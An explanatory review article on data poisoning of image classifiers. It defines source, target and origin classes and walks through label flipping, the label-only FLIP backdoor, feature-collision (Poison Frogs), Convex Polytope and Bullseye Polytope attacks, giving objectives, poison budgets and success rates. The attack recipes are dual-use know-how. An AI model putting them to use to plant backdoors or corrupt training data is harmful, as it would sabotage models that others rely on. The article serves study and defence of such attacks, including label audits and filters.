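# Data poisoning of image classifiers: attacks through chosen classes and attacks through all classes

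## What are the source and target classes of a poisoning attack?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds some training examples, someone else trains a model on the resulting data, and the model makes errors that the attacker wanted. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) notes that most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird, dog or truck.

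Two classes matter in nearly every poisoning attack. The *source class* is the true class of the test images that the attacker wants misclassified. The *target class* is the class that the attacker wants the model to predict for them. If the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a parrot as "dog", the source class is bird and the target class is dog. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its attack with this example.

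### How poisons reach a classifier

An image classifier is usually a neural network, which computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers called weights. The trainer feeds labelled images through the network in small batches. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the trainer adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. One pass through all the images is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens or hundreds of epochs. The earlier layers learn to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer learns boundaries that separate the classes by their features. Training does not check whether the labels are correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which networks fitted their training images perfectly even when all the labels were random.

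In a poisoned training set, the attacker controls some of the examples, which are either added to the clean images or replace some of them. Inserting these examples may take little effort when people build datasets by scraping the web. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker could leave images online and wait for a bot to collect them. The attacker usually manipulates only the data, not the training process.

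The number or share of training examples that the attacker controls is the *poison budget*. Budgets tend to be low, often around 1%, but not all papers calculate the percentage in the same way. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives its "poison-rate" relative to the class whose label the poisons carry. In its flower photographs, a rate of 10% for daisies means 71 poisons, or about 1.8% of the training images. Most authors divide by the whole training set, and "budget" has that sense here.

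The starting weights also matter. In training from scratch, the weights start at random values, and the network learns both its features and its boundaries from the possibly poisoned data. In fine-tuning, the trainer takes a network already trained on other images (a pretrained network) and adapts it with a further, often smaller, set. The trainer can freeze the feature layers and adapt only the last layer, or let every layer change. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" to mean the second kind of fine-tuning, not training from scratch.

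Poisoning is easiest when the feature layers are frozen, because an attacker who knows them can compute a poison's features in advance, and training will not change those features. Huang and colleagues argue that training from scratch is still more exposed to poisoning in practice. It uses large datasets that often come from the web, while fine-tuning datasets tend to be small and well curated.

### Labels, triggers and aims

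An attacker can poison an image by changing its label, its pixels, or both. In *label flipping*, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by labelling some pictures of birds "dog". In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker alters the pixels slightly and every image keeps its correct label. A common limit is to change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The altered images are meant to look correctly labelled to someone inspecting the dataset, but in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found plainly visible distortions in the output of several attacks that claimed clean labels, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

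Some attacks also need a *trigger*, a pattern such as a small patch in one corner, which the attacker adds to an input at test time. Usually the attacker has also put this pattern on some training images, and the network has learned to associate it with a class. This learned response is a *backdoor*. To use it, the attacker has to add the patch to the parrot photograph before the classifier sees it. An attack without a trigger doesn't require changing the photograph, but the attacker generally has to know in advance which photograph the classifier will be given.

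A poisoning attack can use false labels, a trigger, both, or neither. In the clean-label backdoors in *NT-ML* (2025), the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker changes only labels in the training set and introduces the trigger at test time.

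Attacks also differ in how many predictions they are meant to change. A *targeted* attack without a trigger aims to change the prediction for a single *victim image*, here the parrot, and leave all others as they were. Another attacker might want every bird misclassified, or might want to lower the model's accuracy across all classes, which researchers call indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning. Broader attacks are not necessarily more dangerous, because ordinary testing reveals a general loss of accuracy but not a single misclassified parrot.

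### Three meanings of "all classes"

Suppose someone describes a poisoning attack that involves all classes. That could be an answer to any of three questions:

- Which classes do the poisons come from? The true class of a training image that the attacker alters or relabels is its *origin class*. The label under which the image enters the training set is its *training label*.
- Which classes' test images does the model get wrong? These are the source classes.
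- Which classes can the attacker send them to? These are the target classes.

Cinà and colleagues use two related terms: "attack specificity" is which samples are subject to the attack, and "error specificity" is whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or would accept any. These roughly match the second and third questions. Neither term covers the origin of the poisons, which causes much of the confusion about class scope.

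*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor in which the attacker fixes one target class and picks the images to poison at random from the whole training set. The poisons come from every class, and the trigger is meant to make the model assign images of any class to that one target. A clean-label backdoor can aim for the same behaviour at test time with poisons from the target class alone. Poisons that come from many classes are therefore not evidence that the attacker has a choice of outcomes.

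Truong and colleagues vary which classes the poisons come from. In their "one-to-one" poisoning, all poisons come from one class, and in their "many-to-one" poisoning, they come from every class except the target class, which was left out because the attack succeeded more often without it in preliminary runs. "Many-to-one" now usually describes the behaviour of the trained model. A *many-to-one backdoor* makes the model classify triggered images of any class as one target class.

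The attack in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) involves all classes in all three senses. The attacker draws images at random from the whole dataset and, for each class, gives some of them that class's trigger and label. With 2,000 poisons and 1,000 classes, each class receives two. At test time, the attacker chooses the prediction by choosing the trigger. This is a *universal backdoor*, and it is stronger than an "all-to-all" attack has to be. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) defines an all-to-all attack as one that assigns different target labels to different poisoned samples. Under that definition, the attacker might be able to send an image of a parrot to any class, or only to the one reserved for birds.

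### A notation, and six schemes for one parrot

For attacks without a trigger, Huang and colleagues write a scheme as a triple, $(y_p, y_t, y_{\text{adv}})$. The poison class $y_p$ is the class of the images that the attacker alters, $y_t$ is the true class of the victim image, and the adversarial label $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants the model to predict. Because these are clean-label attacks, $y_p$ is both the origin class and the training label. The triple therefore gives the origin, source and target classes, in that order.

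In a *collision*, $y_{\text{adv}} = y_p$. The attacker alters pictures of dogs so that the model classifies the parrot as a dog. *Feature collision*, an older technique that makes the network represent the altered dog pictures almost as it represents the parrot, allows only this scheme. In *self-concealment*, $y_p = y_t \neq y_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker alters pictures of birds so that the model no longer classifies the parrot as a bird. Someone might similarly submit doctored photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid being recognized later. In *multiclass poisoning*, $y_p$ covers many classes while $y_{\text{adv}}$ stays fixed, so altered pictures of birds, frogs, trucks and other classes all help make the model classify the parrot as a dog.

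The table shows these schemes, along with label flipping and the two backdoors, applied to a dataset of ten classes. In the label flipping example, the attacker relabels one class as another, but they could also assign false labels at random.

| Attack | Origin class | Training label | Source class | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | bird | dog | bird | dog |
| Feature collision | dog | dog | bird (one image) | dog |
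| Self-concealment | bird | bird | bird (one image) | any except bird |
| Multiclass poisoning | all ten | each image's own class | bird (one image) | dog |
| Many-to-one backdoor | any class; only dog if clean-label | dog | any, with the trigger | dog |
| Universal backdoor | any | all ten | any, with a trigger | any, according to the trigger |

The target column also determines what counts as success. The *attack success rate* is normally the share of attempts in which the model predicts the class that the attacker chose, so a parrot classified as "frog" is a failure if the attacker wanted "dog". In self-concealment, any wrong prediction counts as a success. This is easier to achieve, so its success rate is not comparable with those of the other attacks.

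### The same words in other papers

Authors in this field use the same terms differently, and "target" causes the most confusion. Shafahi and colleagues call the victim image the "target instance" and its true class the "target class". They alter images from the "base class", which is also the class they want the model to predict for the victim. If airplane is their target class and frog their base class, they want the model to classify an airplane as a frog. By the definitions above, airplane is the source class and frog is the target class. Schwarzschild and colleagues use "target" and "base" the same way as Shafahi and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues use "target class" for the class to be predicted, as do most people who write about backdoors.

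"Poison class" is nearly as unreliable. Huang and colleagues use it for the class of the altered images, but Truong and colleagues use it for the label that the attacker assigns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, mean the class that the attacker wants the victim image to end up in, and they write it $y_p$, a symbol that Huang and colleagues use for something else. The meanings coincide in a collision, which is probably why the clash has done little harm, but they differ in self-concealment and multiclass poisoning.

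The word "source" is somewhat less ambiguous. Truong and colleagues apply "source-class" to any image that receives a trigger, in training or in testing, so their term covers both the origin class and the source class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) includes among its categories source-specific backdoors, whose trigger works on images of chosen classes, and source-agnostic backdoors, whose trigger works on images of any class.

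### The datasets

Most of the experiments use a few public datasets. The smallest is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each class, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Its ten classes include bird, dog, frog, airplane and truck. TinyImageNet has larger images, at 64 by 64 pixels, but each class has only 500 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.

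ImageNet-1K is the most widely used part of the ImageNet collection. It has between 732 and 1,300 training images per class, according to ImageNet's own figures, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021). Schneider and colleagues made three more datasets from its 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes. The table counts all labelled images for these three datasets and only training images for the others.

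| Dataset | Classes | Images | Average per class | Average class as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 1,281 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-2K | 2,000 | 3,024,392 | 1,512 | 0.05% |
| ImageNet-4K | 4,000 | 5,513,146 | 1,378 | 0.025% |
| ImageNet-6K | 6,000 | 7,804,447 | 1,301 | 0.017% |

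The last column matters for attacks that work through a single class. An attacker who alters every dog image in CIFAR-10 controls a tenth of the training set, while one who alters every image in an average class of ImageNet-6K controls about one image in 6,000.

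## How does label flipping limit an attack to chosen classes?

The damage from a given number of label flips depends largely on how the attacker divides them among the classes.

### What 100 flips do to a decision boundary

Consider a training set of ten classes with 1,000 images each, in which an attacker relabels 100 birds as dogs. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for each image, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. Suppose the network can't distinguish the relabelled birds from the rest, so it gives every bird a probability $p$ of being a bird and $1-p$ of being a dog. The average loss over the 1,000 birds is then

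$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. A network that is 99% sure of every bird now has an average loss of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for one that is 90% sure, because each flipped bird adds a loss of 4.6. Training therefore makes the network less confident, but it still classifies a clear photograph of a bird correctly.

Images near the boundary are more vulnerable. Take a blurry picture that a network trained on clean data would call 55% bird and 45% dog. The flips move a tenth of the bird share to dog, which gives 49.5% bird and 50.5% dog, and the prediction changes. In general, if a share $\epsilon$ of the birds carry the label "dog", an image needs a clean bird probability above $1/(2(1-\epsilon))$ to remain a bird. With 100 flips this threshold is 0.56 instead of 0.5. With 500 flips it reaches 1, and even the clearest birds become dogs. (All this assumes that the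 network learns one rule for similar birds. If it memorises some of the false labels individually, the boundary may move less.)

Now suppose the attacker spreads the same 100 flips at random over all ten classes. Only about ten birds lose their label, and about one of them becomes a dog. The blurry picture comes out at 54.5% bird and 44.6% dog, so the prediction stays the same. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derive the general rule. With $c$ classes and a share $\epsilon$ of random flips, a class whose true probability is $m$ appears to have the probability

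$$m\left(1 - \frac{c\,\epsilon}{c-1}\right) + \frac{\epsilon}{c-1}.$$

The same formula applies to every class, so the most probable class stays ranked first until $\epsilon$ reaches $(c-1)/c$, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000. If the false labels for each class go to only $s$ other classes, the limit falls to $s/(s+1)$, or 50% when they all go to one. Concentrated flips do more harm because one wrong class receives all the false labels, whereas random flips in a ten-class dataset divide them among nine.

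These limits apply to an ideal classifier that knows the probabilities exactly. Oyen and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial two-dimensional data with up to ten classes, and accuracy collapsed near those limits. But when they relabelled the points farthest from the boundaries, giving each its most plausible wrong label, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

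By this estimate, an attacker who picks images at random within a class has to relabel about half the class to make the model misclassify its clearest members. That means 2,500 flips in CIFAR-10, or 5% of the training set, and about 640 flips in an average ImageNet-1K class, or 0.05%. The number of flips grows in proportion to the number of classes attacked, so doing the same to every class would take half of all the labels in either dataset.

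### One pair of classes in federated learning

Measurements on real images come from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updated weights to a server, which averages them without seeing the labels. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 participants and made some of them malicious. Each malicious participant relabelled all its images of one class as another, for example all dogs as cats. With five malicious participants, this makes about 500 flips, or 1% of the training set.

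The share of test dogs that the model recognised (its recall for dogs) fell by 6.1 percentage points. Recall for cats rose by 3.0 points, as one would expect if the boundary between the two classes had moved toward the dogs, and the changes for the other eight classes added up to 0.17 points. Relabelling airplanes as birds or automobiles as trucks gave similar results. The experiment shows that the damage stays within the chosen pair, but not how much harm 500 random flips would have done. The evidence for that contrast comes from the theory and the artificial data above.

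When 40% of the participants were malicious, the model recognised no dogs, although its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The collapse came before the theoretical 50%, possibly because cats and dogs look alike and because the server used only five participants per round, so that malicious ones were sometimes in the majority. An operator who watched only overall accuracy might overlook the loss of the dog class. In a test with 1,000 equally large classes, losing one class completely would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

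It is less clear how an attacker should choose the source and target classes. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that pick the target class closest to the source class in feature space, on the theory that similar classes are easier to confuse. Tolpegin and colleagues found no such simple pattern. Their unpoisoned model misclassified dogs as cats 200 times and airplanes as birds only 16 times. Yet when 40% of participants were malicious, recall fell by 73 points for airplanes and 69 for dogs.

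### FLIP: a backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents FLIP, an attack that implants a backdoor by changing only the training labels. Backdoor attackers usually put the trigger on training images, but with FLIP the trigger never appears in the training set. A trainer who collects the images and pays strangers only to label them can therefore still be attacked. In the main experiment, the trigger is a faint wave pattern, the source class is truck and the target class is deer.

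The attacker first trains a private "expert" model on ordinary backdoor data, which consists of the clean images plus a copy of every truck image with the wave pattern added and the label changed to "deer". The attacker saves the expert's weights at intervals during training.

Next comes a search for labels that would push a network in the same direction without any triggered images. From saved weights $\theta_k$, one training step on a batch of the expert's data leads to new weights $\theta_{k+1}$. A parallel step, on the same batch with the triggers removed and adjustable labels in place of the real ones, leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

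$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2},$$

which is the gap between the two results relative to the length of the expert's step. At this stage the labels are "soft", meaning that an image can be partly truck and partly deer.

Finally, the attacker turns them back into ordinary labels. For each image, the attacker compares the scores of the highest-scoring wrong label and the correct label, then flips the labels of the images where the wrong label leads by the most. The procedure does not require the flipped images to be trucks or their new label to be "deer".

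Jha and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with every class except deer as a source class, training the expert on triggered images from all nine. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over ten trained models.

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Source class: truck | Source classes: all but deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 28.0% |
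| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 95.6% |

With the same number of flips, the attack is weaker with nine source classes than with one, except at 150 flips, where both versions mostly fail. With nine source classes, 500 flips achieve roughly what 300 achieve with one, and 1,000 achieve roughly what 500 do. The attacker therefore needs no more than about twice as many flips to cover nine times as many source classes. Accuracy on clean images was nearly the same in both versions, at about 90% with 1,500 flips compared with 92.4% without any.

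Jha and colleagues also tested a simpler method, relabelling the images whose pixels best matched the trigger, and its success depended much more on the number of source classes. With trucks as the only source class, 5,000 flips gave a 94.8% success rate, but this meant labelling every truck in the training set "deer". Clean accuracy fell by about ten points, which suggests that the model had stopped recognising trucks and would classify them as deer even without the trigger. With nine source classes, 5,000 flips gave a success rate of only 30.8%. Raising it to 91.1% took 20,000 flips, which left clean accuracy at 56.5%. FLIP largely avoids this loss of accuracy by choosing labels for their combined effect on the weights.

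The comparison covers one trigger, one network design and one target class, and the figure for nine source classes is an average that could hide classes that resist the attack. FLIP is also less effective in some settings. A trigger of three coloured pixels reached only 29.9% success with 1,500 flips, and an attacker who had seen only a fifth of the training images reached 21.8% with the wave pattern. On TinyImageNet, with a single source class, success levelled off at about 57%.

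### How few flips are enough?

An attacker targeting a single test image may need far fewer flips. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. It defines a dataset's robustness for a test image as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test image the class the attacker wants.

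Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the smallest number of flips is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of flips is quick, but every known method for finding the smallest set takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. It turns each node and each link into a training example, and arranges the test point so that the smallest set of flips has the same size as the smallest cover. A fast way to find the smallest set of flips would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem, for which no fast method is known.

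Instead, they calculate a range for the minimum number of flips. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add the results. Any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test image with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong. Flipping those labels would be enough, so the true minimum can't be higher than that count.

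The range between the lower and upper bounds is often very wide. For pullovers and shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, the average lower bound was 0.01 flips and the average upper bound 1,390, out of 10,800 training images. Part of that upper bound may have little to do with the attack, because it also counts labels that no linear classifier could fit anyway. For handwritten zeros and fours, the average bounds were 0.03 and 10.8 flips out of 1,404 examples, and in one case two flips were enough for a zero to be classified as a four. But training doesn't always find a suitable classifier, even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels behind the upper bound and retrained, the model gave the desired answer for only 17% of the digits, compared with 98% of the clothing images.

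*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives exact guarantees for very wide neural networks, but its method is practical only for a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 by choosing training settings that give every training image equal weight. A class's score is then the sum of the test image's similarities to the training images with that label. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to relabel the images that contribute most to the current prediction.

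Some CIFAR-10 predictions provably stay the same after any 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. The guarantee applies only to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, working on features learned without labels, so it doesn't cover the networks that FLIP attacked.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that the calculation is harder when the attacker wants one particular class. They can quickly compute the fewest flips that produce any wrong answer, because the prediction changes as soon as any other class overtakes the current winner. Finding the fewest flips that produce a particular class is NP-hard, because that class has to beat all the others at once, so here too they calculate bounds.

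### Would a label audit catch the flips?

An auditor can spot wrong labels by looking at the images, but how many they find depends on which images they check. If an attacker relabels 500 CIFAR-10 dogs as cats, a random sample of 500 training images will contain about five of them. Among the images labelled "cat", however, one in eleven is wrong. Concentrating flips on one pair of classes makes them more harmful, but also easier to find for an auditor who checks class by class.

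Honest datasets contain wrong labels too. Jha and colleagues argue that crowdsourced labels are noisy enough for a group of malicious annotators to hide among careless ones, although they don't test this on human auditors. Automatic checks have a related problem, because label noise generally can't be distinguished from genuine overlap between classes without further assumptions about the data, as Oyen and colleagues point out. When they tested recent methods for handling noisy labels, accuracy still fell if the errors depended on the content of the images. An auditor can correct a wrong label without knowing whether it is malicious, but first has to recognise it as wrong, which is harder for a blurry dog labelled "cat" than for a truck labelled "deer".

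Automatic filters had mixed results against FLIP. With 500 flips and the wave trigger, two common filters left the attack's success rate at about 85%, while a third, SPECTRE, reduced it to 0.2%. In federated learning, the server can't inspect labels, but it can look for suspicious weight updates. *AntiFLipper* (2025) identified the malicious participants in tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

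## Why do feature-collision attacks need poisons from the target class?

Unlike label flipping, feature collision leaves every label correct, so it can only make the classifier give the victim image the label that the poisons already have. An attacker who wants a parrot classified as a dog therefore has to alter pictures of dogs.

### The Poison Frogs objective

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in 2018 under the name Poison Frogs. The attacker picks a victim image $x_t$ and a base image $x_b$, which is an ordinary picture from the target class. The poison is the image $x$ that minimises

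$$\lVert f(x)-f(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer. The feature term, on the left, is small when the network represents the poison almost as it represents the parrot. The pixel term, on the right, is small when the poison still looks like the original dog. A larger $\beta$ gives a cleaner picture but a less exact collision. Both terms can be small together because slight changes to the pixels can change the features a great deal.

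To find the poison, the attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps many times. The first step changes the pixels to reduce the feature term. The second takes a weighted average of the changed image and the base image, which pulls the changed image back toward the dog. The attacker needs the network's weights for this but not the rest of the training data. An attacker could plausibly have the weights when the trainer adapts a public pretrained network.

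The objective contains no label. Whoever labels the poison sees a dog and writes "dog".

### One poison, followed through fine-tuning

Suppose the trainer freezes the feature layers and trains only the last one. That layer has a list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the class's score for an image is $w_k\cdot f(x)$ (leaving out a constant). The network converts the scores into probabilities $q_k$. If the trainer takes one step of size $\eta$ on a poison $x_p$ with the label $y$, cross-entropy training changes the parrot's score for class $k$ by

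$$\eta\,(\mathbb{1}[k=y]-q_k)\;f(x_p)\cdot f(x_t),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the poison's label and 0 for every other class. Since $f(x_p)$ is almost equal to $f(x_t)$, this step has nearly the same effect as training on the parrot itself with the poison's label.

If the network initially gives a poison 90% for bird, 6% for dog and 4% for frog, training on it with the label "dog" raises the dog score by 0.94 units and lowers the bird score by 0.90. Clean pictures of birds have the opposite effect, but the last layer can hardly classify two images differently when their features are nearly identical, so once the network has learned to classify the poison as a dog, it will usually classify the parrot as a dog too.

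If the attacker alters a picture of a frog instead, the parrot's frog score rises by 0.96 units and its dog score falls by 0.06, which moves it toward "frog". Altering a picture of a bird raises the parrot's score for "bird", the correct label, so self-concealment doesn't work. The attacker also can't combine poisons from several classes, because they would have conflicting labels at the same place in feature space.

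Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, by training its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. The training set had 900 clean images of each class and one poison. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the victim, and it always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change to 2 steps per colour value, and when they added cats as a third class.

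This setting was easy for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit the poison whatever its label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning, which reuses a pretrained network for a new task.

### Fifty poisons when every layer changes

A single poison failed when the trainer updated all the layers. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Shafahi and colleagues altered a frog picture so that its features nearly matched those of an airplane, then continued training a small pretrained network on the poisoned data. After training, the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, and the airplane's were still close to those of other airplanes. The decision boundary in the last layer had hardly moved, whereas in the dog and fish experiment it had rotated by 23 degrees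 on average.

The collision had exploited flaws in the earlier layers. Training the network to recognise the poison as a frog corrected those flaws, which separated the poison from the airplane.

To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the victim image, at 30% opacity, into each base image before optimising it. They also used about 50 poisons made from different base images, or 0.1% of the training set. The network then had to find features that separated the victim from all 50 poisons, despite the traces of the victim in each. It often failed, and the victim moved with the poisons into the target class. About 60% of attacks succeeded with dog poisons and bird victims, and 53% with frog poisons and randomly chosen airplane victims.

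The attack failed without the overlay, without the optimisation, or when all the poisons came from one base image. Huang and colleagues later repeated the experiment without the overlay, and the attack failed again. But the overlay makes the poisons less convincing as clean-label images. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their frog images did not always look clean, although an auditor who hasn't seen the victim image may not recognise the faint airplane.

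### Surrounding the victim image

Feature collision also depends on knowing the trainer's network. Different networks compute different features, so a poison that coincides with the parrot in a surrogate model's feature space may be far from it in that of the trainer's model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Convex Polytope, which places several poisons around the victim image in feature space instead of on top of it.

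Suppose the poisons $x_1,\dots,x_n$ all have the label $\ell$, and the victim's features are a weighted average of theirs, $f(x_t)=\sum_j c_j f(x_j)$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Let $m_i(x)$ be the score of class $\ell$ minus the score of another class $i$. In a linear last layer, the victim's margin is the same average of the poisons' margins:

$$m_i(x_t)=\sum_j c_j\,m_i(x_j).$$

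If the classifier assigns every poison to $\ell$, all the margins on the right are positive, so the victim's margin is positive and the classifier assigns the victim to $\ell$ too. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the victim lies outside the region spanned by the poisons, some linear classifier assigns all the poisons to $\ell$ but not the victim.

The victim can therefore lie anywhere in a region instead of close to one point, which leaves more room for differences between networks. The attacker optimises the poisons to surround the victim in many surrogate models at once, while randomly switching off some neurons (dropout) so that each surrogate behaves like many slightly different ones.

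Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogate networks of six designs to alter five ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked 50 frog images, one at a time, on eight networks, two of which had designs not found among the surrogates. With frozen feature layers, plain feature collision succeeded less than 50% of the time on every network, while Convex Polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it on most. When the trainer updated every layer, Convex Polytope almost always failed unless the poisons surrounded the frog's features in several layers. With that change, it succeeded more than 60% of the time on the designs used as surrogates.

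*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) addresses a weakness in Convex Polytope. Convex Polytope's objective is satisfied once the victim is just inside the region, so the victim tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. Bullseye Polytope gives all $n$ poisons the same weight, $1/n$, and minimises the distance between the victim's features and the average of the poisons' features. This puts the victim near the centre. It also removes the slow search for weights, so making five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002.

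A slower version, which averages over three random dropout patterns, beat Convex Polytope by about 7 percentage points with frozen feature layers and 27 points when all layers changed. To test whether centring was responsible, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal, especially on unfamiliar designs.

Both methods rely heavily on good surrogates. When the surrogates and the victim's network had no training images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time. In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the attacker one surrogate and 25 poisons among 2,500 fine-tuning images. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used that network with its feature layers frozen, but in only 8.5% when the victim used other designs. Aghakhani and colleagues reused the benchmark's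 poisons and found that success fell to 10% even when the victim's network had the same design as the surrogate but different weights.

Surrounding the victim with poisons, as Convex Polytope does, isn't always more effective than colliding with it. Schwarzschild and colleagues used several surrogates and tested both attacks on unfamiliar network designs. With 50 poisons, feature collision succeeded about 20% of the time and Convex Polytope 22%. With 250 poisons, as many images as the whole target class had in the training set, feature collision reached 69% and Convex Polytope 37%.

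### One known image, one label

Even when an attack uses several poisons, they must all come from the target class. The averaging argument works only if every poison has the label $\ell$, and it then implies that the victim also gets $\ell$. If the poisons around a parrot were frogs, trucks and cats, a classifier could fit all of them and still classify the parrot as a bird, and nothing would favour "dog".

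The victim image, unlike the poisons, can come from any class, even one the network doesn't have. Aghakhani and colleagues made CIFAR-10 networks, which have no flower class, classify photographs of flowers as ships. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time after a filter removed training images whose labels disagreed with those of their 50 nearest neighbours.

Some target classes are easier to attack than others. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target classes in CIFAR-10 and succeeded in 41% of attempts. They made 360 attempts with each target class, and 209 succeeded for truck but only 59 for airplane. Because the poisons have to come from the target class, an attacker who wants an image classified as an airplane can't use truck poisons to improve the odds.

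Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original feature-collision and Convex Polytope experiments, then changed one condition at a time to see how much the attacks depend on the exact photograph and other conditions. Tom Goldstein, who co-wrote the papers that introduced both attacks, took part in the retest. Mirroring the victim image from left to right reduced feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%.

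| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original experiment | 92% | 88% |
| Victim image mirrored | 7% | 40% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 steps | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining with normalised, randomly cropped and mirrored images | 42% | 37% |
| Feature layers pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

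The original experiments differed in network, number of poisons and size of training set, so the columns show how sensitive each attack is, not which is stronger. When the trainer's network was pretrained on a different dataset, which is the more realistic form of transfer learning, Convex Polytope did better and feature collision did much worse.

Bullseye Polytope can be extended to target an object instead of a single photograph. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features of five photographs of a car, taken from different angles, and used five frog poisons to surround that average. When the feature layers were frozen, the network classified new views of the car as a frog about half the time, over 16 percentage points more often than when the attacker used a single photograph. None of these experiments made a network misclassify a whole source class, such as every bird.

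### Why collisions fail in training from scratch

Huang and colleagues tested feature-collision poisons on networks trained from scratch, using altered dog images to attack bird images. The success rate was 0% at every poison budget.

The likely reason is that the feature extractor changes during training. The attacker computes the collision on a surrogate that is already trained, but the attacked network learns its features while training on the poisons, which are labeled "dog" from the first epoch. The correction that separated a single poison from its victim image in fine-tuning can therefore happen throughout training. By the end, the network has learned to represent the altered dogs as dogs, and they no longer affect how it classifies the parrot.

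Schwarzschild and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-10 with random pairs of classes and 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set. Feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials, Convex Polytope in 0.7% and Bullseye Polytope in 2.3%. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, since a classifier that is wrong about 6% of the time puts an average of roughly 0.7% of images into any particular wrong class. Gradient matching, which was designed for training from scratch, succeeded in 26% of trials.

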